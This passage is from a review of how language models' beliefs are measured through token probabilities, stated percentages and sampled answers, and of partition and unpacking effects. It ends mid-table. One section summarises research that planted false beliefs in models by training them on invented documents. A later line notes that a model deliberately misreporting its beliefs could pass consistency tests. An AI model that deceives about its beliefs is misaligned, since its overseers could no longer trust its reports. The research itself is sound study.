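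*Failure to Mix* tests whether models can act as random number generators. A model that fails may still have a good estimate of an uncertain fact, just as a person who knows that a coin is fair may be bad at inventing a random series of flips. The experiment shows that a model can have the correct probability in its reasoning and still not reproduce it in its answers. This undermines the assumption that sample frequencies match the model's estimate, but it doesn't show how a model answers when it is uncertain and nobody has given it a target probability.

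Jang and colleagues come closer to this situation with opinion surveys. They gave GPT-4o a description of a person, asked it to answer a survey question as that person, and repeated the request 50 times. For 57% of the person-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same, although nobody had specified a distribution. These answers still do not directly measure belief about a fact. The model may have been unsure what the person would say and given its best guess each time.

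On questions with correct answers, Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chat models were overconfident: their sampled answers agreed with one another more often than their accuracy justified. Reasoning could make models underconfident instead. On simple maths problems, base models that reasoned first almost always gave the right answer more often than any other answer, but well below 100% of the time. Whether sampled answers are too concentrated or too spread out therefore depends on the training, the task and whether the model reasons.

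The size of the error also varies. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an early chat model on several tests. This corresponds to a power of about 2.5, far below the 17 that Jang and colleagues' figures imply. Even at a power of 2.5, splitting an event into two equal options would lower its log-odds by 1.04.

Agreement among sampled answers is especially hard to interpret when the answer is wrong. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that models writing code often settle on one solution with high certainty and still fail the task. Such a model may be sure and mistaken, or it may be unsure and always choose its best guess. Both cases produce the same frequencies, so a researcher would need another measure to tell them apart.

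A defender of frequencies could respond by varying the prompt as well as repeating it. Jang and colleagues tried this on the survey questions, randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt. The average error against real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In two open models, the combined answers also moved closer to the distribution each model stated when asked for it directly. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on more substantial changes to the prompt.

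The frequency view is more plausible if credence is the frequency of an answer over many reasonable ways of asking, but the credence then depends on which ways are chosen. If half of the prompts list natural causes as one option and half list them as three, the result is an average of two partition-dependent frequencies, and a different mixture of prompts would give a different credence.

### A direct comparison with token probabilities

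Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured the same beliefs with token probabilities and with samples. They were studying ways to give models false beliefs by training them on invented documents, and wanted to know whether the models also began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. In one method, which they call grafting, they train the base model and add the resulting changes to the chat model. The usual method is to train the chat model directly.

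For the token measure, Nutter and colleagues used questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and compared the scores of the two possible completions. For most wordings, the two completions together had a median probability below 5%, so the measure ignored most of what the model might have written. To check the results, they sampled eight replies per question at a temperature of 0.8, and another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-14B after training on the documents. The made-up names are ones the researchers invented that do not appear in those documents.

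| Version of the model | Real things: token score | Real things: samples | Known fiction: token score | Known fiction: samples | Made-up names: token score | Made-up names: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 91.3% | 99.7% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Grafted | 90.9% | 97.9% | 28.6% | 8.1% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Trained directly | 91.5% | 98.5% | 52.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% | 58.2% |

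Sampling widened the gap between real and unreal things in every row. The two measures still showed nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.974 across 72 combinations of model, training stage, method and type of thing.

Part of the difference comes from the procedures. The token scores are length-normalised. When both completions have two tokens, this takes the square root of each probability, which flattens the scores (*a* = 0.5). Sampling at temperature 0.8 instead sharpens the probabilities (*a* = 1.25). The wider gap is therefore not clear evidence that the samples reflect stronger beliefs.

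The judging model could also answer "unknown". In Llama-3.3-70B, the directly trained version treated made-up names as real more often than the grafted version did, by 44 points in the token scores. In the samples, the difference was 60 points when the researchers discarded the unknown verdicts, 44 when they counted them as denials, and 25 when they counted each as half. The way they grouped the answers therefore affected whether sampling increased or reduced the difference, but not its direction.

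### How many samples a partition effect needs

Frequencies are also expensive. To compare two wordings, a researcher needs enough replies to distinguish a real shift from chance. For a shift of size d near 50%, the usual formula for the number of replies per wording is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 50%. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a shift of five percentage points therefore requires about 1,570 replies per wording. A study of 24 events with two wordings each would need about 75,000 replies, and each reply could be thousands of tokens long if the model reasons at length.

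Smaller samples can detect only large effects. By the same formula, Yang and Zhang's 100 replies per wording can reliably detect a shift of about 20 points, and Nakkiran and colleagues' 50 replies can reliably detect a shift of about 28. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 replies were often enough for a useful measure of uncertainty, but they wanted to predict which answers were wrong rather than compare two frequencies for the same event.

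A researcher who only wants the average effect can spread the replies over many events, for example by sampling ten replies per wording for each of 157 events. This works best if the shifts are similar across events. If splitting raises the frequency of some events and lowers that of others, the average shift could be close to zero even though every frequency changed.

Testing models that always choose the likelier option would take far fewer replies. If splitting an event took its frequency from nearly 100% to nearly zero, ten replies per wording would be enough to show the change, but the frequency could reverse this way even if the model's estimate stayed the same.

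## The view that belief lies behind every readout, and the view that there is none

On the latent-state view, a language model's token probabilities, stated probabilities and sample frequencies are noisy measurements of one underlying degree of belief, which researchers cannot observe and have to infer. The view treats this belief like a doctor's suspicion that a patient has kidney disease. The doctor may put the probability at 70%, order a blood test and refuse to bet against the diagnosis. Her belief helps to cause all three acts but is distinct from them, and each is imperfect evidence of it.

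This view can rest on interpretationism, a theory of mind associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, so it does not require anyone to find the belief inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald explain the theory in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024): a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition, unlike apples. Very simple creatures could also meet it, because the theory does not require consciousness or intelligence.

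### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea experimentally in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, an observer who infers it from some of the model's answers should be able to predict the rest.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, such as whether the patient had the disease. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about every case, once each at a temperature of 1.

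| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Version for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Give a number between 0 and 1 |
| Verbal scale | 1 | Choose from five steps between "very unlikely" and "very likely" |
| Range | 1 | Choose which of five ranges contains the probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
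| Bet | 4 | Win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease, otherwise lose 1 |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing the disease costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a needless screening |

The last three types match one another. A bet that wins two points or loses one has a positive expected value when the probability of winning is above 1/3, and screening is worthwhile above the same probability of disease when missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

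Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assigns each case a single number z between 0 and 1, the inferred belief. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability q of "yes" follows

ln(q/(1−q)) = α + β ln(z/(1−z))

The constants α and β differ between prompts, but β is always positive, so "yes" becomes more likely as z rises. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, the language model outputs "yes" 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when z is 1/3 (its decision threshold) and 80% when z is 0.5. A larger β with the same threshold would make the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt.

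Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants on one set of cases and tested the predictions on another. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. It extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, and 0.5 is chance.

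For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weak models scored much lower. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, barely changed the predictions. For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers left an entire type of decision or domain out of the fitting.

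### What one stated percentage recovers

Smolin and Wilder next inferred z from the stated probability alone and compared the resulting predictions with those based on all the answers except the one being predicted. For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, since chance is 0.50. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of z, and z itself was less closely related to the models' decisions.

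This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probability is connected to its other behavior, but weaker evidence that stated probability is the best readout. A yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, so a single decision would carry less information than a stated number even if it reflected z just as faithfully. Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering. A model deciding whether a probability exceeds 20% may write down an estimate and compare it with 20%. The stated number would then predict the decision partly because the decision was itself based on a stated number.

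A stricter test is whether the stated number contains everything about the case that the decision reflects. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in half of them. If the disease is more common in that half, the diagnoses reflect information that the number left out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for such information in four medical datasets, using GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations.

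The stated numbers failed this test in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but the missing information was often small. Adding the diagnosis to the stated number reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions also generally moved in the same direction as the stated probability. The one clear exception was Llama's diagnoses of children with fever.

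### The scale and the partition

Smolin and Wilder's method does give stated probability a special role, because they define the scale of z so that the average stated probability equals z. If a model's percentages were all too high, z would be too high as well, and sensible decisions would look overcautious. For example, suppose a model correctly accepts the two-to-one bet only when the probability is above 33%, but writes "45%" for cases at that boundary. Its betting threshold would then appear to be 45%.

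The anchor cannot explain why one model has different thresholds for equivalent decisions, because those decisions all use the same scale. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the matching decision in another form, while GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed threshold in every form. The anchor also explains little of the 90% figure, because concordance depends only on the order of the cases and each decision prompt has its own α and β.

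These constants describe how a model responds to a belief, and they may not carry over from one subject to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models kept their relative willingness to take risks across domains, but that how sharply they responded to belief varied. A model's bets could therefore change because this response changed, even if its belief stayed the same.

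None of the 16 prompts changes the partition. Kidney disease is always one event, never split into mild, moderate and severe disease or listed with other diagnoses. The prompt with five ranges divides the probability scale rather than the event, and each domain has only one set of ranges. Smolin and Wilder also did not read token probabilities or count repeated answers to the decision prompts. Their results support the view that a single number lies behind a model's percentages and decisions when the description of the event stays the same.

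A partition effect could leave their predictions intact. Suppose unpacking the disease into its stages added 0.35 to the log-odds of "yes" for every patient. In the earlier example, α would rise from 1.39 to 1.74 and the apparent threshold would fall from 33% to 30%, but z would predict the answers equally well. Concordance would fall only if the effect varied enough between patients to change their order. The latent-state view is therefore compatible with partition dependence, but it does not determine which description gives the right number. If a patient's probability is 60% under one description and 70% under the other, z is about 0.6 or 0.7 depending on which description sets the scale.

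It is also unclear whether z belongs to the model or to a single reply. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. Both results suggest that part of the belief forms during the reply.

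### The case against a prior credence

A sceptic can go further and deny that the model had any credence before the question. On this view, each prompt starts a new computation that constructs an answer, so a packed and an unpacked question produce two answers, neither of which is a distorted reading of a third number. Yamin and colleagues raise the same possibility when they warn that a stated probability may be text with no connection to the model's other outputs.

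Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a broader objection from Emily Bender and colleagues that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns in text without representing the world. Supporters of this objection point to models that accept contradictory premises in different conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a good way to predict text. They also cite a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model and changed the moves it predicted by altering that representation.

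Representing a board is not the same as having a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, focus on this difference. They think models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a second network to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, but Keeling and Street note that this would also work if the model merely had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

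They add that the usual readouts might miss a model's credences even if it has them. A single stated percentage is one of several the model could have written. Sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1 avoids the distortions that temperature and truncation cause in sample frequencies, but nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.

Keeling and Street's objection to token probabilities also applies to the assent-based definition, which counts only assent and dissent. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" also express attitudes to a proposition. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, the 12% measures how likely the word is, while the word expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two scales. They also object that any rule for reading a credence from one prompt arbitrarily favours one wording.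 Packed and unpacked descriptions posed the same problem for the assent-based definition.

If the sceptic is right that a language model has no credences, its partition dependence is not a failure of rationality. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational person, who violates the standards for belief, from an arational toaster, to which those standards do not apply. The model would also be arational, so two answers that sum to 140% would be a defect in its output rather than an inconsistency in its beliefs.

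The two sides also mean different things by "credence". Keeling and Street mean a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. They contrast this with a behaviourist notion, common in economics, of credence as a quantity that an observer derives from an agent's choices. Smolin and Wilder's z is closer to the behaviourist notion, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their results do, however, count against the claim that a capable model's stated percentage is disconnected from its decisions.

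### Framing in people and models

Inconsistency alone cannot show that models lack beliefs, because people give inconsistent answers too. Smolin and Wilder point out that people respond to framing, act against their stated opinions and violate the rules of probability. The people whose judgments of natural causes did not add up presumably still had beliefs about causes of death. They would have agreed under almost any wording that heart disease kills more people than lightning.

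This reply defeats a quick argument from inconsistency, but it does not establish that models have beliefs. For interpretationists, whether a model has a belief depends on how much of its behaviour attributing the belief explains, and the theory sets no exact minimum. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a borderline case. The study could predict models' choices in new cases, but those choices seldom matched exactly across prompt variants and repeated samples, and the models' own reports only partly identified what drove them. It concludes that the evidence supports a weak form of belief, local to a particular decision. A model could have such a belief when asked about "natural causes" without it carrying over to the unpacked list.

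### Coherence, accuracy and prediction

Arguments about readouts often rely on different tests of belief. The first is coherence, which requires the numbers to obey the rules of probability, so that the probabilities of an event's parts sum to the probability of the whole. The second is accuracy, which requires the numbers to match the facts, for instance by being well calibrated. The third is whether a number predicts the model's other answers and decisions. Yamin and colleagues connect this test with a criterion that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein call "use".

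A readout can pass the first test and fail the third. In the invented example below, a model decides whether to treat four patients for a disease. One readout divides the token probabilities of "disease" and "healthy" by their sum. The other uses percentages the model states in separate prompts.

| Patient | Token probability: disease / healthy | Stated probability: disease / healthy | Does the model recommend treatment? |
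|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 80% / 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 30% / 90% | No |
| 3 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 70% / 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 25% / 95% | No |

The token probabilities sum to 1 for every patient because the researcher divided them by their total. But the token probability of the disease is higher for both untreated patients than for either treated one, so it predicts the decisions worse than chance would. The stated percentages are incoherent because they sum to 120%, yet they separate the treated patients from the untreated ones perfectly. Dividing them by 120% would make them coherent, giving 67%, 25%, 58% and 21% for the disease. Their order would stay the same, so they would predict the decisions equally well.

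A readout's accuracy is also separate from how well it predicts the model's decisions. A readout that gives every patient the same number, as the model that always wrote "60%" did, can be well calibrated, but it cannot predict which patients the model will treat. Even a false belief can guide decisions reliably. Yamin and colleagues found that recalibrating the stated probabilities against the true outcomes did not make them sufficient summaries of what the decisions reflected.

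They also compared coherence with decisions by dividing patients according to a further attribute. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% probability of diabetes and a 60% probability of exercising, and puts the probability of diabetes at 10% if she exercises and 30% if she does not. The last three figures imply that her probability of diabetes is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%, instead of 20%. Such discrepancies were typically much larger in the language models than in a conventional statistical predictor, and the models that did well on the decision tests were not necessarily coherent.

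Passing the decision tests is also only limited evidence of belief. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a set of stated probabilities passes both of their tests, the model's choices are indistinguishable from those of some approximately rational agent who holds those beliefs. The proof covers only the cases in the test, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

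## Do the same questions show a stronger effect in one readout?

Distinguishing a change in a model's estimate from a change in how it answers requires more than one readout from the same model on the same questions. Four studies collected such readouts, at least in part. Only one of them also described the same event in two ways, and it did not collect stated probabilities for one of the descriptions.

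### Ten questions about each item

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another: entailment, neutral or contradiction. The other 60 contain passages from a medical study, and the task is to judge whether they support an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer to its research question. Three yes-or-no questions go with each label. For entailment, they are:

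- "Is it true that the label is entailment?"
- "Is it true that the label is not entailment?"
- "Is it true that the label is either neutral or contradiction?"

A tenth question, "Which label applies?", lists all three labels as options. Every prompt also defines the labels and states that they are mutually exclusive.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, with its reasoning mode turned off, and asked each question in a separate prompt. To get token probabilities, they ended the prompt with an instruction to answer yes or no in one word. To get stated probabilities, they ended it by asking for the probability of each answer. They also questioned Jev, the service that Rajput and colleagues tested. Because Jev and Qwen are different systems, a difference between their results could come from the model as well as from the readout.

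### A statement and its negation

The probabilities of "the label is entailment" and "the label is not entailment" should sum to one. The study contains 480 such pairs, one for each of the three labels per item. In the table, "yes" to both means both probabilities were above 0.5, and "no" to both means both were below 0.5.

| Readout | Average distance from one | Average signed error | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Pairs off by more than 0.1 |
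|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 | 66.5% |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 | 11.9% |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 | 19.0% |

For the same model and questions, the token probabilities were more than twice as far from coherence as the stated ones, and they erred in the opposite direction. The averages also give a rough comparison on the log-odds scale. They provide two estimates for "not X", the first being one minus the average answer for X and the second being the average answer to the negated question. In log-odds, the second estimate is 1.17 lower than the first for token probabilities and 0.26 higher for stated ones.

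A preference for the word "no" could produce these errors. If it lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 0.6 in every answer, probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 would become 0.22 and 0.52, close to Qwen's average token probabilities of 0.24 for the labels and 0.50 for their negations. The power rule and a pull toward 50% cannot produce these errors, because both treat "yes" and "no" alike.

However, a constant bias toward "no" would hardly matter when the model is confident, since it would lower 0.99 only to 0.98. Li and colleagues found an average error of 0.272 even among pairs where the token probability of the label was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. In many of these pairs, the model gave a label a very low probability but did not give a high one to the statement that the label did not apply. For entailment, the two token probabilities averaged 0.11 and 0.42. The error therefore seems to come from how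 the model answers questions about everything other than a label. Jev's errors, by contrast, fell from 0.142 where it was least confident to 0.018 where it was most confident.

The smaller error of the stated probabilities is partly due to round numbers. Qwen used only eight different values in its 960 stated answers, and 70% of the answers were 0.95 or 0.05. Those two values sum to 1, so a model that gives 0.95 for a label and 0.05 for its negation is perfectly coherent, whatever its finer estimates are. The errors were large when they did occur, since the 57 pairs that were off by more than 0.1 must have been off by at least 0.28 on average to produce the overall figure of 0.122. The change in the final instruction could also have contributed to the difference between the readouts, because Kim and Kang found that context alone can change token scores.

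Both questions in this part of the study divide the outcomes into one label and everything else, so the partition stays the same. The result shows that the size and direction of an incoherence can depend on the readout. This makes it plausible that partition effects also depend on the readout, but does not demonstrate it.

### Three labels that should sum to one

The questions about single labels allow a test of subadditivity. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the answers to these questions should average 1/3. Li and colleagues reported how far each readout's average was from 1/3. Multiplying each average by three gives the mean total for the three labels.

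| Readout | Sentence pairs | Medical questions | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probability | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Jev | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

Jev's total was above one for 159 of the 160 items, which is the pattern support theory describes in people. Qwen's token probabilities show the reverse, with a total below one for 132 items.

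The stated probabilities are almost additive overall only because the errors in the two groups of items cancel out. On the medical questions, the two readouts clearly erred in opposite directions, with the stated probabilities adding up to 0.22 more than one and the token probabilities to 0.18 less. On the sentence pairs, the total of the stated probabilities was much closer to one. Which readout is less additive therefore depends on the subject. These are averages, and totals for individual items could have been further off in both directions.

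Token probabilities give a different result when the model is also asked about the whole. When asked about two labels separately, Qwen gave them token probabilities that summed to 0.48 on average. When asked whether the label was either of the two, it gave about 0.44. The parts exceed the whole by 0.041, which is mild subadditivity. For Jev, the difference is 0.137. The three-label total seemed superadditive because it was compared with one, the value that logic requires, rather than with an answer from the model. If Li and colleagues had asked whether the label was one of the three, Qwen's tendency to give "yes" a low probability might have kept that answer below one as well.

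### Naming the parts

"Not entailment" and "either neutral or contradiction" describe the same event, but the second description lists its parts. This comparison is the closest to the classic unpacking experiments. Support theory predicts a higher probability for the second description, but both systems gave it a lower one on average, by 0.063 for Qwen's token probabilities and by 0.050 for Jev. In log-odds, calculated from the average answers, the shifts are −0.25 and −0.22. For the affirmative label, however, Qwen gave the negation a lower token probability than the list of the two other labels.

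Several features of the design make this weak evidence against an unpacking effect in language models:

- Every prompt had already named and defined all three labels. Unpacking works in people because it brings forgotten possibilities to mind, and here there was nothing to forget.
- The packed description contained the word "not". A difference between the two descriptions could come from how a model handles negation. A category name such as "natural causes" would avoid this.
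- In 29.8% of the prompts that listed two labels, "yes" and "no" together received less than 0.8 of Qwen's probability, compared with 1.5% for the other yes-or-no questions. A question with "either" and "or" may invite the model to name one of the two.
- There was no control for rewording. Li and colleagues note that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording in general.

When Li and colleagues dropped the readings in which "yes" and "no" had a low total probability, the average error for a label and its unpacked complement fell from 0.343 to 0.278, slightly below the error for a label and its negation. Some of Qwen's apparent resistance to unpacked descriptions could therefore come from the readout, although the remaining pairs may have been easier.

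The main gap is that Li and colleagues collected stated probabilities only for the labels and their negations. Nobody knows whether Qwen would state a higher or lower probability for "either neutral or contradiction" than for "not entailment". The token result is a poor guide to this, because Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions on negation. Filling the gap would take 480 more prompts to Qwen, which anyone can download.

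The tenth question compares separate and joint questioning within one readout. The token probability of a label differed by 0.131 on average between the yes-or-no question and the list of three labels. Rescaling the separate answers to sum to 1 reduced the difference only to 0.085, so most of it was not due to their total. For Jev, rescaling increased the difference slightly, from 0.091 to 0.096.

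### Answers about chance and simulated choices

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to questions about probability with the probabilities they give to the outcomes. In one test, a person chooses at random between two, four or six lettered options, and the prompt states that all are equally likely. The prompt ends just before the chosen letter, and the researchers read the token probability of each letter. In the explicit version, they asked for the probability that the person chooses A and offered five fractions to choose from.

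The models' explicit answers treated the options as equally likely, but their token probabilities strongly favoured A. The table gives the results for Mistral Large and the range across all ten open models in the study.

| Number of options | Correct probability of A | Mistral Large | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.36–0.91 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.24–0.79 |

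The fall from 0.81 to 0.41 is not partition dependence, because A's true probability also falls, from 1/2 to 1/6, and a consistent model should change its answer. The ignorance prior cannot explain why both answers are too high, because a complete pull toward equal shares would give the correct values. The power rule cannot explain it either, because it leaves equal probabilities equal at any temperature. The remaining explanation is a preference for the letter A or for the first option.

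This preference could still distort a real partition experiment. Mistral Large's odds for A were 4.3 times the correct odds with two options, 2.5 times with four and 3.5 times with six. Suppose a researcher keeps A first and splits its only alternative into three parts, going from two options to four. If the preference weakened by the same amount, A's log-odds would fall by 0.55 even if the model's estimate stayed the same.

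The study therefore shows a disagreement between two ways of asking, rather than strictly between token and stated probabilities. The explicit answer was also a token probability, that of the letter beside the correct fraction, and the models chose a number from a list rather than producing one. Sample frequencies at a temperature of 1 would agree with the simulated choices.

A medical example from the same study shows why the wording of the two questions matters. Mondal and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics on hospital workers implying that a worker named Sam had a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. Asked for the probability of anxiety, the model chose the correct rounded answer, 11%, with a token probability of 99.96%. When completing a sentence about what Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it gave "anxiety", the less likely of the two, a token probability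 of 99.08%.

Favoring anxiety is an error, because burnout is more likely. But the sentence has to be completed with the most likely condition, so a perfect model would put nearly all of its probability on burnout, although the chance of burnout is only 14.6%. In this case, the 99% is the probability that the model picks anxiety as the most likely condition, and only its explicit answer estimates Sam's chance of having it.

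### Estimates for Bayesian networks

The same difference affects a larger comparison. A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables with tables of conditional probabilities, such as the probability of lung cancer in people who smoke. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, had language models fill in these tables for 80 published networks and measured how far the results were from the published values. They tried three methods:

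- **Token probability:** the prompt asked for the most probable state of a variable, and the researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers.
- **Separate stated probabilities:** the model estimated each state in its own prompt, and the researchers divided the estimates by their total.
- **Joint stated probabilities:** the model wrote the whole distribution in one reply.

Separate estimates were more accurate than joint ones for seven of eight models, and Jhang found a difference in the same direction. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the first numbers in a joint reply can bias the later ones, and that the whole distribution may be too hard for a model to estimate in one prompt.

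Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, but this result isn't decisive because the method put them at a disadvantage. The prompt asked for a choice rather than an estimate, as in Sam's case. The researchers also recorded a probability of zero for any state missing from the 20 most likely answers, which happened in 12% of cases for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Nafar and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes probabilities of zero. If the published probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, equal shares have an error of 0.53 bits. A readout of 1 and 0 has an error of about 2.2 bits, with the small correction they used to avoid infinite values, even though it is closer to the published probabilities in percentage points. The poor score is good evidence against treating the token probability of a chosen state as a forecast, but weak evidence about the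 token probability of "yes" in answer to a question about one state.

Nafar and colleagues tested accuracy, not partition dependence. They kept each variable's states the same throughout, and they divided the separate estimates by their total, which removed any sign of subadditivity. But their material would suit a partition experiment. For example, the variable for a building's year of construction has five periods as its states. A researcher could merge the last four into "1955–1980", repeat the separate and joint requests, and check whether the first period's probability changed.

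### Confidence when the evidence changes

*From Evidence to Belief* is the only one of the four studies to use all three readouts. In it, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school maths, with and without a passage of evidence. They measured each model's confidence in its answers by token probability, stated number and repeated sampling. The table summarises how confidence changed.

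| Change in the evidence | Token probability | Stated probability | Sample frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence added | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | Rose slightly | No significant change | Rose slightly |
| Irrelevant passage added | Fell | Fell | No clear fall |
| Strong evidence instead of weak | No rise | Rose | Rose |

In the last comparison, both passages contained the correct answer, but one was more reliable, for example because it described a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation. Each readout disagrees with the other two in one row of the table. A readout can react strongly to one change in the prompt and hardly at all to another, so the results don't support the idea that one readout is more sensitive than the others overall.

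Kim and colleagues changed the evidence, not the partition. They also did not keep the event fixed, because the model stated its confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the passage. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.851 to 0.714, but its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the lower confidence was at least partly justified.

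The result for irrelevant passages still matters for unpacking, because listing an event's parts makes the prompt longer. If the added words lower the token and stated probabilities but don't change the sample frequency, the readouts will differ for a reason unrelated to the event's parts. A comparison would need a packed description of similar length to rule this out.

### The results side by side

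Of these results, only the negation and additivity tests give a difference in the size of the effect between token and stated probabilities for the same model and nearly the same prompts. In the table, "distance" means average absolute error. The two rows for Jev come from a different system.

| Study | Readout | Questioning | Effect | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Token | Separate | Statement and negation | Total too low | Distance 0.293, signed error −0.264 |
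| Li and colleagues | Stated | Separate | Statement and negation | Total too high | Distance 0.122, signed error +0.054 |
| Li and colleagues | Token | Separate | Sum of three labels | Too low | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Stated | Separate | Sum of three labels | Depends on the subject | 0.91 and 1.22 |
| Li and colleagues | Jev's probability | Separate | Sum of three labels | Too high | 1.14 |
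| Li and colleagues | Token | Separate | Unpacking | Lower when unpacked | −0.063 |
| Li and colleagues | Jev's probability | Separate | Unpacking | Lower when unpacked | −0.050 |
| Li and colleagues | Stated | Separate | Unpacking | Not measured | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Token | Separate against joint | Same label in both formats | Not reported | Distance 0.131, or 0.085 after division by the total |
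| Mondal and colleagues | Token | Joint | First of several equal options | Too high | 0.81, 0.45 and 0.41 instead of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17 |
| Nafar and colleagues | Stated | Separate against joint | Accuracy | Separate better | Seven of eight models |
| Nafar and colleagues | Token | Joint | Accuracy | Worse than stated | Worse than random numbers |
| Kim and colleagues | All three | One answer per prompt | Stronger evidence | Stated and sampled confidence rose, token probability did not | *p* = 0.015 (stated) and 0.038 (sampled) |

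## Does the shift come from the list of options or from the model's estimate?

Suppose a model gives "an infection" a probability of 50% when the only other option is "another cause", but gives infections a total of 65% when pneumonia, sepsis and other infections are listed separately. The model's estimate may have risen because the new list mentions sepsis, which had played no part in its earlier answer. Alternatively, the estimate may be unchanged, and the total may be higher only because three of the four options are now infections.

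The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the number as a credence. If naming sepsis changed the model's estimate, the higher figure could be better informed, but if the shift came only from the list of options, the extra 15 points carry no information about the patient.

### What each explanation predicts

Three changes to a list of options can help tell the explanations apart. In the table, A starts with a probability of 40% and B with 60%.

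| Change to the list | If only the estimate matters | If the list itself matters |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant option | The odds between A and B stay the same | The odds can move |
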